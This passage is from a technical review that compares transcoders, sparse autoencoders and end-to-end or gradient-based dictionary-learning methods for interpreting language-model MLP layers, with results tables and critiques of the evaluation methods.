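Neither study gives a threshold for downstream loss, and nobody has audited absorption or unlearning in this way. The best available check for those metrics is whether the same method wins with every training seed and at several values of L0.

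## Transcoders and autoencoders trained on the same MLP layers

The most direct way to test whether using a model's structure improves a feature decomposition is to train a transcoder and an SAE on the same MLP layer with the same data, then score both. Dunefsky and colleagues made the first careful comparison in 2024. Paulo and colleagues followed in January 2025 with more than a hundred times as much training data and automated scoring. They found that transcoder latents are clearly easier to explain than SAE latents, and that skip transcoders damage the model's predictions less than SAEs do. The smaller damage is due to the skip path and, on the largest model, also to the SAEs' poor reconstruction.

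### The first comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a series of transcoders and a series of SAEs on MLP outputs for each of three models, GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, varying the strength of the L1 penalty within each series. Each transcoder and SAE had 32 times as many latents as its model has dimensions, or 24,576 on GPT2-small and 65,536 on Pythia-1.4B. Every run used the same 60 million tokens in the same order, with the same random seed and learning rate.

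Each run gives one point on a graph of L0 against the model's loss after patching, measured on 3.2 million tokens. On all three models, the transcoders' curve was as good as or better than the SAEs', and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models.

Dunefsky and colleagues lacked the compute to tune the learning rate separately for each method, so they tuned it on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs. This favoured the transcoders, and they acknowledge that other settings might have put the SAEs ahead. The best rates for the two methods may well differ. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used a peak rate of 0.005 for SAEs and 0.003 for transcoders when they trained both on the small model SmolLM2-135M.

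To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. Here they used an SAE on MLP inputs, so both encoders took the same vectors as input. The transcoder had an L0 of 44 and left the model with a loss of 3.35, close to the SAE's 48 and 3.36. The rater saw the texts that most activated each latent, in shuffled order, and did not know which method a latent came from.

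| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on a single token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The two methods score roughly the same in the first three rows, but 50 latents per method are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The 95% range for the difference in interpretable latents runs from about 10 percentage points in the SAE's favour to 22 in the transcoder's. The last row is stronger evidence of a difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. A likely reason for the gap is that the MLP's input still contains the embedding of the current token. An SAE trained on that input has to reconstruct the embedding whether or not the MLP uses it, while a transcoder can leave out anything that does not affect the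 MLP's output.

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded only that transcoders are at least on par with SAEs, and their evidence (one seed, a shared learning rate and a hundred rated latents) could not support a much stronger claim. They mainly wanted to trace circuits through MLPs, and for that purpose transcoders only had to match SAEs.

### The larger comparison

Paulo and colleagues made a stronger claim in their title, that transcoders beat SAEs. They trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and skip transcoders on the same MLP layers. On Pythia-160M they also trained plain transcoders. They used 8 billion tokens per network and TopK with $K$ set to 32, 64 or 128, and the dictionaries had between 32,768 and 131,072 latents.

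Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, four from each tenth of the latent's activation range. The same model then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, so guessing gives 50%. The fuzzing and detection scores cover about 500 latents per network, and the scores for simulation, which requires more compute, cover 50. Each cell in the table below lists the scores for the SAE, the plain transcoder (if it has one) and the skip transcoder, in that order. The loss increase is a percentage of the original loss.

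| Model | $K$ | Loss increase (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.47 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.30 / – / 0.42 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.35 / – / 0.51 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 |
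| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 0.34 / – / 0.44 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 0.35 / – / 0.44 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 |

The skip transcoder beats the SAE in every row, on every measure. The interpretability gaps are large for this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability often distinguishes poorly between designs. By Chanin's estimate of evaluation noise, a difference of about 2 points is enough to separate two detection scores on 500 latents, and the smallest gap here is 3.8 points.

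A common worry about SAE latents is that they seem to represent one thing in the texts that activate them most, but fire on unrelated things at lower strengths. Paulo and colleagues also found that explanations lose accuracy at lower strengths for all three methods, but more slowly for both kinds of transcoder. The judge produced fewer false positives with transcoder explanations.

On fuzzing at $K=32$, the lead falls from 11.8 points on Pythia-160M to 8.5 on Llama and 4.1 on Gemma, the largest model. Model family, training text and dictionary size all change along with model size, so the drop is not clean evidence that the advantage shrinks with scale, but it is a reason not to assume that the Pythia figures carry over to larger models.

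### The lower loss comes from the skip path

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder damages the model's predictions more than the SAE does. It increases loss by 1.23% at $K=32$, compared with 1.10% for the SAE, and by 1.46% at $K=64$, compared with 0.79%. In results for six individual layers of the same model, the plain transcoder explains less variance than the SAE in five layers and ties in the sixth, and its loss increase is never lower than the SAE's. With the skip path added, the loss increase drops below the SAE's in all six layers.

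The plain transcoder's loss increase is larger at $K=64$ than at $K=32$, which is strange because doubling the number of active latents should reduce the error, as it does for the SAE and the skip transcoder. Paulo and colleagues give one value per setting, so this could be variation between training runs or a run that went badly. The comparison at $K=32$ and the layer results are better evidence.

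Dunefsky and colleagues, by contrast, had found that plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs on loss. The two studies differ in their sparsity mechanism, training length and tuning, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Quirke and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 comparison, report that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and say the skip connection fixes this.

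The skip path helps because it removes the limit on rank. If $S$ is the set of latents active on a token, a small change in the input changes the skip transcoder's output according to the matrix

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{\text{in}}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(S)}\,W_{\text{enc}}^{(S)} + W_{\text{skip}},$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{(S)}$ keeps only the columns, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{(S)}$ only the rows, that belong to $S$. The first term has rank at most $K$, so 32 in most of these experiments. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can have full rank, which is 768 on Pythia-160M. The latents then only have to model how the MLP departs from a fixed linear map.

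On Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds only about 0.6 million parameters to roughly 50 million. Training starts with $W_{\text{skip}}$ and the decoder at zero and the output bias at the average MLP output, so the network initially outputs that average for every input, then learns both paths together.

An SAE can't use a linear skip connection in the same way. Its input and target are the same vector, so the linear path could copy the vector and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. The comparison at equal $K$ is therefore less even than it looks, because the skip transcoder builds its output from 32 latents plus a dense term that $K$ does not count. A closer control would use linear regression to predict the MLP's output from its input, then train an SAE on the regression's error, much as *ReSAE* does between layers. Paulo and colleagues did not run this control.

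The skip connection also reduces interpretability in a way the scores don't measure. Whatever goes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ bypasses the latents, so explanations of the latents don't cover it. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a singular value decomposition might make the matrix interpretable, but they leave this to later work. They also suggest comparing $W_{\text{skip}}$ with a separately derived linear approximation of the MLP to show how much of the MLP's computation the skip connection performs.

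The interpretability gain, however, does not depend on the skip path. The plain transcoder already scores 10.8 points above the SAE on fuzzing at $K=32$. The skip path adds one more point at $K=32$ and 3.2 points at $K=64$.

### Layer by layer, the other scores are mixed

Paulo and colleagues also ran SAEBench's basic reconstruction, sparse probing and absorption evaluations on individual layers. Each pair in this table gives the SAE's score first and the skip transcoder's second. Lower is better for loss increase and absorption. A dash marks a missing score.

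| Model, layer | Variance explained (%) | Loss increase (%) | Sparse probing (%) | Absorption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 10 | 16.5 / 67.1 | 1.1 / 0.5 | 71.5 / 70.6 | 36 ± 20 / 29 ± 13 |
| Gemma, 14 | 17.0 / 72.4 | 1.1 / 0.5 | 80.0 / 76.0 | 33 ± 19 / 25 ± 18 |
| Gemma, 18 | 20.9 / 81.7 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 78.9 / 75.2 | 26 ± 24 / 53 ± 20 |
| Gemma, 22 | 21.6 / 73.2 | 1.6 / 0.5 | 76.1 / – | 24 ± 22 / 19 ± 30 |
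| Pythia-160M, 0 | 99.4 / 99.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 69.3 | 96 ± 6 / 60 ± 16 |
| Pythia-160M, 2 | 82.3 / 85.3 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 59.8 / 66.0 | 15 ± 14 / 34 ± 15 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 75.9 / 87.4 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 67.7 / 69.4 | 19 ± 19 / 41 ± 18 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 | 81.0 / 86.5 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 65.9 / 69.9 | 8 ± 16 / 31 ± 26 |
| Pythia-160M, 8 | 87.8 / 90.3 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 71.6 | 18 ± 17 / 45 ± 22 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 86.5 / 88.8 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 69.0 / 73.7 | 36 ± 29 / 34 ± 25 |
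| Llama, 0 | 93.0 / 93.8 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 69.9 / 69.5 | 81 ± 13 / 5 ± 3 |
| Llama, 2 | 73.8 / 80.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 69.5 / 72.4 | 30 ± 22 / 42 ± 5 |
| Llama, 4 | 63.3 / 81.2 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 70.9 / 74.5 | 47 ± 19 / 61 ± 28 |
| Llama, 6 | 57.8 / 78.9 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 69.9 | 83 ± 9 / 36 ± 15 |
| Llama, 8 | 63.3 / 82.8 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 72.2 / 69.9 | 66 ± 13 / 75 ± 10 |
| Llama, 10 | 69.9 / 84.4 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 74.9 / 73.6 | 45 ± 21 / 52 ± 16 |
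| Llama, 12 | 71.1 / 77.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | – / 74.6 | 9 ± 11 / 45 ± 19 |
| Llama, 14 | 71.1 / 75.8 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 71.1 / 75.3 | 0.1 ± 0.4 / 52 ± 20 |

Whether the SAE or the skip transcoder scores higher on sparse probing depends on the model. The SAE leads at layers 10, 14 and 18 of Gemma, by 2.9 points on average. The skip transcoder leads at five of the six Pythia layers, with an average lead of 2.9 points across all six, and at four of the seven Llama layers. The largest gap in either direction is 6.2 points, but with a single-latent probe, a gap would have to be about 10 points to exceed the noise between training runs.

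A tie on probing is still mildly surprising, because probing measures how well latents preserve information about the text, which SAEs are trained to do and transcoders are not.

The SAE has the lower absorption score at 11 of the 18 layers, but most differences, including those at all four Gemma layers, lie within the error ranges. At the five layers where the ranges do not overlap, the skip transcoder does better at three and the SAE at two. The scores also vary widely in a way that looks unrelated to depth. For example, the Llama SAE scores 83% at layer 6 and 0.1% at layer 14.

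In their introduction, Paulo and colleagues claim improved quality on both probing and absorption. Their results section more cautiously describes probing as similar, with a small lead for skip transcoders in later layers, and absorption as similar but noisy. The tables support this more cautious description, except that the late-layer lead does not hold at layer 18 of Gemma. Paulo and colleagues also give a sensible reason not to expect a gain on absorption, which is that a transcoder changes what the latents have to predict but keeps the sparsity rule that encourages absorption.

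### How good were the SAEs?

The Gemma SAEs explain only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which is very low for a network with 131,072 latents whose input is the vector it reconstructs. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues trained on Pythia explain 76 to 99%, and the Llama SAEs explain 58 to 93%.

SAEs can explain much more of the variance at almost the same place in the same model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a public Gemma Scope SAE on the MLP outputs of layer 13. That SAE explains 70% of the variance with only an eighth as many latents. The two SAEs were trained differently and may differ in L0, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of about 50 points suggests that something went wrong on Gemma.

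A few tokens with very large activations may be the cause. An SAE that reconstructs them poorly would have low explained variance even if it handled ordinary tokens well, and its modest loss increase of 1 to 2% is consistent with this. The skip transcoders handled the same tokens better, perhaps because a dense linear path can carry a few very large values without using any latents. Whatever the cause, the headline result for Gemma, a loss increase of 0.53% against 1.60%, compares the skip transcoder with an SAE that was probably far from its best.

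The objection weakens the interpretability result much less. If badly trained SAEs caused the gap, it should be largest on Gemma, but it is smallest there. The Pythia-160M SAEs reconstruct well and still score more than 10 points lower.

Paulo and colleagues advise people who plan to train several dictionaries on a model to consider transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs, but they did not train any residual-stream SAEs for comparison. They base this advice on earlier work by Balagansky and colleagues, who found that SAEs on neighbouring residual-stream layers learn very similar features, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. This is a good argument that training SAEs on neighbouring residual-stream layers wastes compute, but it doesn't show that MLP transcoders describe the residual stream better.

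Converting a skip transcoder to the residual stream by adding the identity matrix does not change this, because the latents stay the same. Everything earlier layers wrote passes through the dense path, and the latents represent only what this MLP adds.

### What the higher interpretability score measures

In the 2025 comparison, the SAE encodes the MLP's output, while the transcoder encodes the MLP's input. Fuzzing and detection scores depend only on the encoder, so the transcoder's 11-point lead on Pythia could have two explanations. Learning the MLP's input-output map may produce better latents, or patterns in MLP inputs may be easier to describe in words than patterns in MLP outputs. If the second explanation is correct, an ordinary SAE trained on MLP inputs would score just as well.

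It is not yet known how much of the transcoder's lead comes from its objective. Scoring an SAE on MLP inputs with the same pipeline would settle this, but Paulo and colleagues did not include one. The closest evidence is the blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, who compared transcoders with such an SAE. They found near parity, but their sample was too small to rule out a 10-point gap.

These scores also do not test the directions that latents write to the output. The best evidence on those directions comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who compared a transcoder with an SAE on MLP outputs in a model whose true output directions are known. The transcoder's directions were closer to the true ones.

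*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that the scores also depend on the quality of the explanation. The scores can also be too high. For example, one of Quirke and colleagues' latents got perfect fuzzing and detection scores with an explanation about the verb "search" and similar words, yet it failed to fire on several uses of those words. The tests missed this because the non-activating passages were random, and few random passages contain the word "search". A test with deliberately similar passages might have caught it.

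Average scores can also mislead, because they depend on how latents are weighted. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary skip transcoders with a binary version, in which each latent is either on or off, on SmolLM2-135M. The binary version scored as well or better when all latents counted equally, but often worse when they were weighted by how often they fire, because it had more latents that fire constantly and mean little. Paulo and colleagues report unweighted averages, and their transcoders have fewer very frequent latents than their SAEs and more rare ones. Weighting by frequency could therefore widen or narrow the gap.

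A high score is also weak evidence of a latent's importance to the model. Quirke and colleagues grouped the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, with about the same number of firings in each group, and deleted one group at a time. Each deletion had the same effect on the model's loss, except for the two groups with very high scores.

### Tests that do not carry over to transcoders

Paulo and colleagues left out SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests because they could not adapt them to transcoders. These tests remove a concept by changing the latents that represent it, which assumes that the latents hold all the information at that position. A residual-stream SAE comes close to this. A transcoder covers only one MLP's contribution, so anything that earlier layers wrote about the concept stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it.

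SAEs on MLP outputs have the same limitation, so this counts against single-MLP methods in general. Ye and colleagues ran such tests anyway, applying RAVEL, which tests causal editing, to the Gemma Scope SAE and transcoder at layer 13. The edits changed the intended attribute in only 0.2% of cases for the SAE and 1.0% for the transcoder. Isolation scores were high, at 0.99 and 0.94, mostly because edits that change almost nothing also leave the other attributes alone. The SAE scored higher on spurious correlation removal, at 0.17 versus 0.10, but Ye and colleagues found that metric highly unstable, which is consistent with Chanin's advice to drop it.

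### An independent test on Gemma

Ye and colleagues also provide a useful check on the main result. They are not connected with either earlier group, and they used SAEs and transcoders that Google trained with nearly the same recipe, which avoids the doubt about the Gemma SAEs of Paulo and colleagues. The transcoders have no skip path.

| Score at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B | SAE on MLP outputs | Transcoder |
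|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 |

The transcoder reconstructs less well than the autoencoder, as the plain transcoders did on Pythia-160M. It scores 0.008 higher on both interpretability and probing, a difference too small to distinguish from evaluation noise. The absorption scores vary too much to tell the methods apart.

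This is weaker support for transcoders than the 2025 paper gives, but it doesn't contradict that paper outright. On SAEBench's interpretability test, both methods score within 0.08 of always answering "no", which leaves little room to show a difference. The explainer and judge models also differ from those of Paulo and colleagues. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of SAEs on two models, finds that choices such as the text corpus, the examples drawn and the explainer model dominate the variance in these scores, so gaps measured by different pipelines are hard to compare. Each study also covers few training runs, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder latents vary more between runs when they do not match a single MLP neuron.

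Ye and colleagues also ran a blind rating of 50 latents per method, with one author as the only rater. It favoured the transcoder more clearly, as the rater could interpret 27 of its latents and only 15 of the SAE's. But most of the extra latents were superficial, responding to a particular word, punctuation or digits. The transcoder had 16 of these and the SAE had 6. The transcoder had 11 latents that track a broader concept, such as a topic or a sentiment, and the SAE had 9.

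Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse, with 16 single-token latents for the SAE and 6 for the transcoder. The two ratings used different models and categories, but the location of the SAE could explain the disagreement. Their SAE was on MLP inputs, where the current token's embedding is still present, and had more shallow latents than the transcoder, while the Gemma Scope SAE was on MLP outputs and had fewer. If that explanation is right, part of the transcoder's lead over SAEs on MLP outputs comes from simple word-level patterns that its encoder can read directly from the input.

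## Autoencoders trained on their effect on the model's output

Transcoders use what one MLP does with its input. An SAE can also take account of all the computation after its layer, if its training loss penalises errors by how much they change the model's predictions. SAEs trained this way can match an ordinary SAE's downstream loss with about half as many active latents. Most of the evidence suggests that the latents themselves are no better, though this is less clear.

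### Why squared error can pick the wrong direction

Suppose an activation varies along two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$. Its value along $u$ is 0 or 20, and its value along $v$, $b$, is 0 or 2. The two values are independent and each option is equally likely, so the variances are 100 and 1. No later layer uses $u$. The log-odds of one possible next token over the only other are $2(b-1)$, so the model gives the first token a probability of 12% when $b=0$ and 88% when $b=2$.

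Now allow the SAE a single latent, and let its bias fill in the average of whatever the latent leaves out.

| Direction of the latent | Squared error | FVU | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 1% | 0.33 |
| $v$ | 100 | 99% | 0 |

Training on squared error puts the latent on $u$. The reconstruction looks almost perfect, but with it patched in, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of 50% on every text. Training on KL divergence puts the latent on $v$, which preserves the predictions but loses 99% of the variance.

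The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect in real models, though the mismatch is less extreme. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2 and found only a weak correlation between a perturbation's length and the change in the model's loss. A perturbation's effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

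### End-to-end SAEs need fewer active latents

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three losses on the same SAE architecture, with the language model's weights frozen. The SAE replaces the residual stream $h_\ell$ with $\hat h_\ell$, which changes the later states to $\hat h_k$ and the predictions from $p$ to $\hat p$:

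$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \lambda\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\|\hat h_k-h_k\|_2^2$$

A local SAE is an ordinary SAE. The end-to-end SAE's loss has no reconstruction term at any layer. The downstream variant (e2e+ds) has none at its own layer, but its loss penalizes differences from the original activations at all later layers.

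They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on about 410 million tokens, using the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT2-small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. The table compares SAEs with roughly equal loss increases, then SAEs with roughly equal L0. Each cell lists the values for the local SAE, the end-to-end SAE and the downstream variant, in that order. The original model's loss was 3.139.

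| Layer | L0 at similar loss | Loss increase | L0 when matched | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 / 33.4 / 36.2 | 0.016 / 0.020 / 0.015 | 18.4 / 18.6 / 17.9 | 0.101 / 0.043 / 0.039 |
| 6 | 69.4 / 27.5 / 36.8 | 0.144 / 0.145 / 0.124 | 42.8 / 39.7 / 36.8 | 0.228 / 0.099 / 0.124 |
| 10 | 162.7 / 62.3 / 70.2 | 0.122 / 0.131 / 0.144 | 74.9 / 62.3 / 70.2 | 0.202 / 0.131 / 0.144 |

The local SAE needs 1.9 to 2.6 times as many active latents to reach a similar loss. It also uses more latents over the whole dataset, for example 26,000 at layer 6 compared with 15,000 for the downstream variant. The end-to-end SAE had a similar advantage on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on simple stories.

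End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, but the extra compute does not explain the gap. Braun and colleagues gave the local SAE a larger dictionary in one test and twice the training data in another, and neither change noticeably helped.

Some of the gap may come from the L1 penalty, though. Because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, a reconstruction that is too short can still lead to nearly the right predictions. The end-to-end SAE could therefore lower its penalty by shrinking its reconstructions, with little effect on the predictions, while any shrinkage increased the local SAE's squared error. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 56% for the downstream variant and 92% for the local SAE (excluding the first token).

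TopK removes that difference, and the advantage of end-to-end training then looks less certain. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone matched or slightly outperformed end-to-end training.

### Interpretability stays about the same

Braun and colleagues used simulation to measure the interpretability of about 200 latents per SAE, comparing only the local SAE and the downstream variant. A positive difference means the downstream variant was more interpretable.

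| Layer | Difference at similar L0 (95% interval) | Difference at similar loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar loss, the local SAE has about twice as many active latents, so its lower scores at layers 2 and 6 probably reflect its lower sparsity. At similar L0, the scores do not detectably differ. The simulation also covered only texts that strongly activate a latent, so the scores provide little information about weaker activations.

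Olmo and colleagues had three people rate the interpretability of 128 latents per method without knowing which method each latent came from. The methods included end-to-end SAEs with TopK and no downstream term. The raters found their latents slightly less interpretable than those of ordinary TopK SAEs.

Local SAEs have more latents with nearly the same direction than the downstream variant does, which suggests that they split one feature into several. At layer 6, the local SAE has separate latents for "led by", "killed by", "posted by" and other uses of "by", while the downstream variant has latents that fire on "by" or "from" in many contexts. But in one region of the dictionary, the downstream variant has 48 latents, mostly for the token that separates documents, and the local SAE has two. Merging the uses of "by" is an improvement only if the model treats them alike, which Braun and colleagues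 did not test directly.

### The right output by the wrong route

An end-to-end SAE can produce the right predictions in a way the original model doesn't. Suppose layer 6 represents that a text is about France, and layer 9 uses this to raise the probability of "Paris". An SAE at layer 6 could write the direction for "Paris" directly into the residual stream. The output might be the same, but the latent would bypass the computation that the original model performs in layer 9.

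The experiments give good reason to worry about this. At similar loss, the end-to-end SAE had much larger reconstruction errors than the local SAE at every later layer. Correcting for the shorter vectors reduced the errors a lot, but the pattern remained. Similarly, when Karvonen finetuned SAEs, leaving out squared error barely changed the model's loss but made the reconstructions much worse. Olmo and colleagues also report that end-to-end latents seem to influence the model less than ordinary latents. They cite Lee and Heimersheim's suggestion that end-to-end SAEs exploit regions of activation space that the model does not normally use.

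Retraining with a different random seed barely changed the relation between L0 and loss for any of the three training losses. The local SAE and the downstream variant also learned similar directions with both seeds, but the end-to-end SAE learned quite different ones. If dictionaries this different can give the same output, a good loss is weak evidence that any one of them contains the model's own features.

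The downstream term penalises shortcuts such as writing "Paris" at layer 6, because they make layers 7 and 8 differ from the original even if the predictions are perfect. The variant kept most of the gain in sparsity, and its reconstruction errors in the later layers were almost the same as the local SAE's.

This is only a partial answer, because the term reintroduces squared error. The residual stream carries a direction forward unless some layer erases it. In the two-direction example, an SAE that drops $u$ could therefore leave a squared error of 100 at every later layer, and a large enough $\beta$ would make its one latent represent $u$ again. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features.

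Their best example of a dropped direction comes from layer 10, where they set $\beta$ to 0.05, compared with 2.5 at the other two layers. The direction is almost exactly that of the very large activations at the first token. When they replaced its value at all other positions with values from different texts, the KL divergence in the predictions was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The local SAE reconstructed this direction faithfully. The downstream variant reproduced it well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). This is what the method should do with an unimportant direction, but the result may depend on the low $\beta$.

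### Gradients as a guide to which latents matter

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss and change how TopK selects latents. Their gradient SAE keeps the $K$ latents with the largest values of

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,\bigl|d_i\cdot\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\bigr| ,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's next-token loss as a function of the activation. The factor after $\beta$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. The selected latents keep their ordinary activations $z_i$. Latents with little influence rarely make the selection and so receive few training updates, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct activations from influential directions.

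They set $\beta$ to 100,000. The derivatives they report average only about 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the gradient term is typically two to three times as large as the activation. In the two-direction example, the latent for $u$ has a derivative of zero, so when active its score is just its activation, 20. The latent for $v$, with an activation of 2, scores higher than that if its derivative exceeds 0.00009.

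On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 14 million training tokens, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and increased the model's loss slightly less. At $K=32$, 34% of its latents never fired, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The advantage on loss held on larger versions of GPT-2.

Olmo and colleagues also tested steering. They multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it points to most strongly, then added the direction to the residual stream and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE's latents as for TopK latents, with less added probability on other tokens. The most influential latents of both SAEs were about equally strong, and the averages differed because the gradient SAE had fewer latents with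 no effect. Human raters found the gradient SAE's latents about as interpretable as TopK latents.

This is the best evidence that information about the output can improve latents, but the test closely resembles the selection rule. The rule favours directions that affect the next-token loss, and directions score well on the test if they promote particular next tokens. A latent that represents the grammatical number of a subject, for example, might strongly affect later layers and still score low. Olmo and colleagues say they have not studied steering above the level of tokens.

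The loss result has another weakness. The gradient used to choose latents depends on the actual next token, which the model does not have when it makes its prediction. This could account for some of the small gain.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, change the SAE's input instead. They estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, using its activation and the gradients of the score of the predicted class, and train an SAE to reconstruct these contributions. They did measure the result against SAEs trained on activations, but only in image classifiers:

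- In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, contribution latents correlated better with image classes, especially in the middle layers. Removing the channels that a latent weights most also damaged the intended class more selectively.
- In ViT-B, a vision transformer, removing channels was again more selective with contribution latents, most clearly in the late residual stream. In the deeper half of the model, removing the channels picked out by activation latents hurt unrelated classes more than the intended one. But activation latents correlated better with the classes, both in the residual stream and in attention.

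The correlations in ResNet-50 arise partly because the contributions are calculated for the class the network predicts, and so already depend on that prediction. Removing channels is a better test, although it also measures something close to what the contributions estimate. For language models, Melander and colleagues measured only how long the contributions take to compute, so the method's results provide no evidence yet about language features.

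### Sparser connections between latents

Another group of methods uses derivatives between layers to make the connections between features simpler. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$, with the loss

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j}\right| .$$

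The last term penalises the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output latent depends on each input latent. This penalty pushes the SAEs towards latents with few connections to each other. With 32 active latents on each side, at most 1,024 of the derivatives are non-zero for a token, which keeps the calculation manageable. Training the pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, about twice the 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

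Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new term well. On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the Jacobian became much sparser, but reconstruction and downstream loss were slightly worse. Fuzzing scores stayed about the same. The method also produced much sparser Jacobians on trained models than on copies with random weights, which suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the models learned.

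Jacobian SAEs make each output latent easier to trace back to a few input latents, but they don't make individual latents easier to interpret. Farnik and colleagues did not compare them numerically with transcoders, arguing that the two methods are used to answer different questions. A transcoder latent stands for a piece of the MLP's computation, while a Jacobian SAE shows which input features an output feature depends on.

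An earlier method with a similar aim did poorly on language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) rewrites activations in a basis aligned with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between layers and removes directions that do not affect the output. It isolated relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification. On TinyStories-1M and GPT2-small, the features were no more interpretable than principal components. Their connections were sparser in some cases but remained fairly dense. Superposition is one possible reason for the failure, since a basis can't have more directions than the activation has dimensions.

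### A better loss without a new dictionary

Two results from 2025 suggest that matching the loss from end-to-end training mostly doesn't require a different dictionary. A different dictionary should be necessary if end-to-end training improves the loss by finding better features.

Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then finetuned them for 25 million tokens with the loss

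$$\tfrac12\left(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right),$$

resetting $\alpha$ for every batch so that both terms had the same size. In his experiments, finetuning closed 20 to 50% of the gap between the patched model's loss and the original's. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat end-to-end training on all 500 million tokens when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, in about half the time. At 20 active latents it did worse and had not finished converging. Both the finetuned and the end-to-end SAEs kept squared error at their own layer, so this comparison does not cover the exact losses that Braun and colleagues used.

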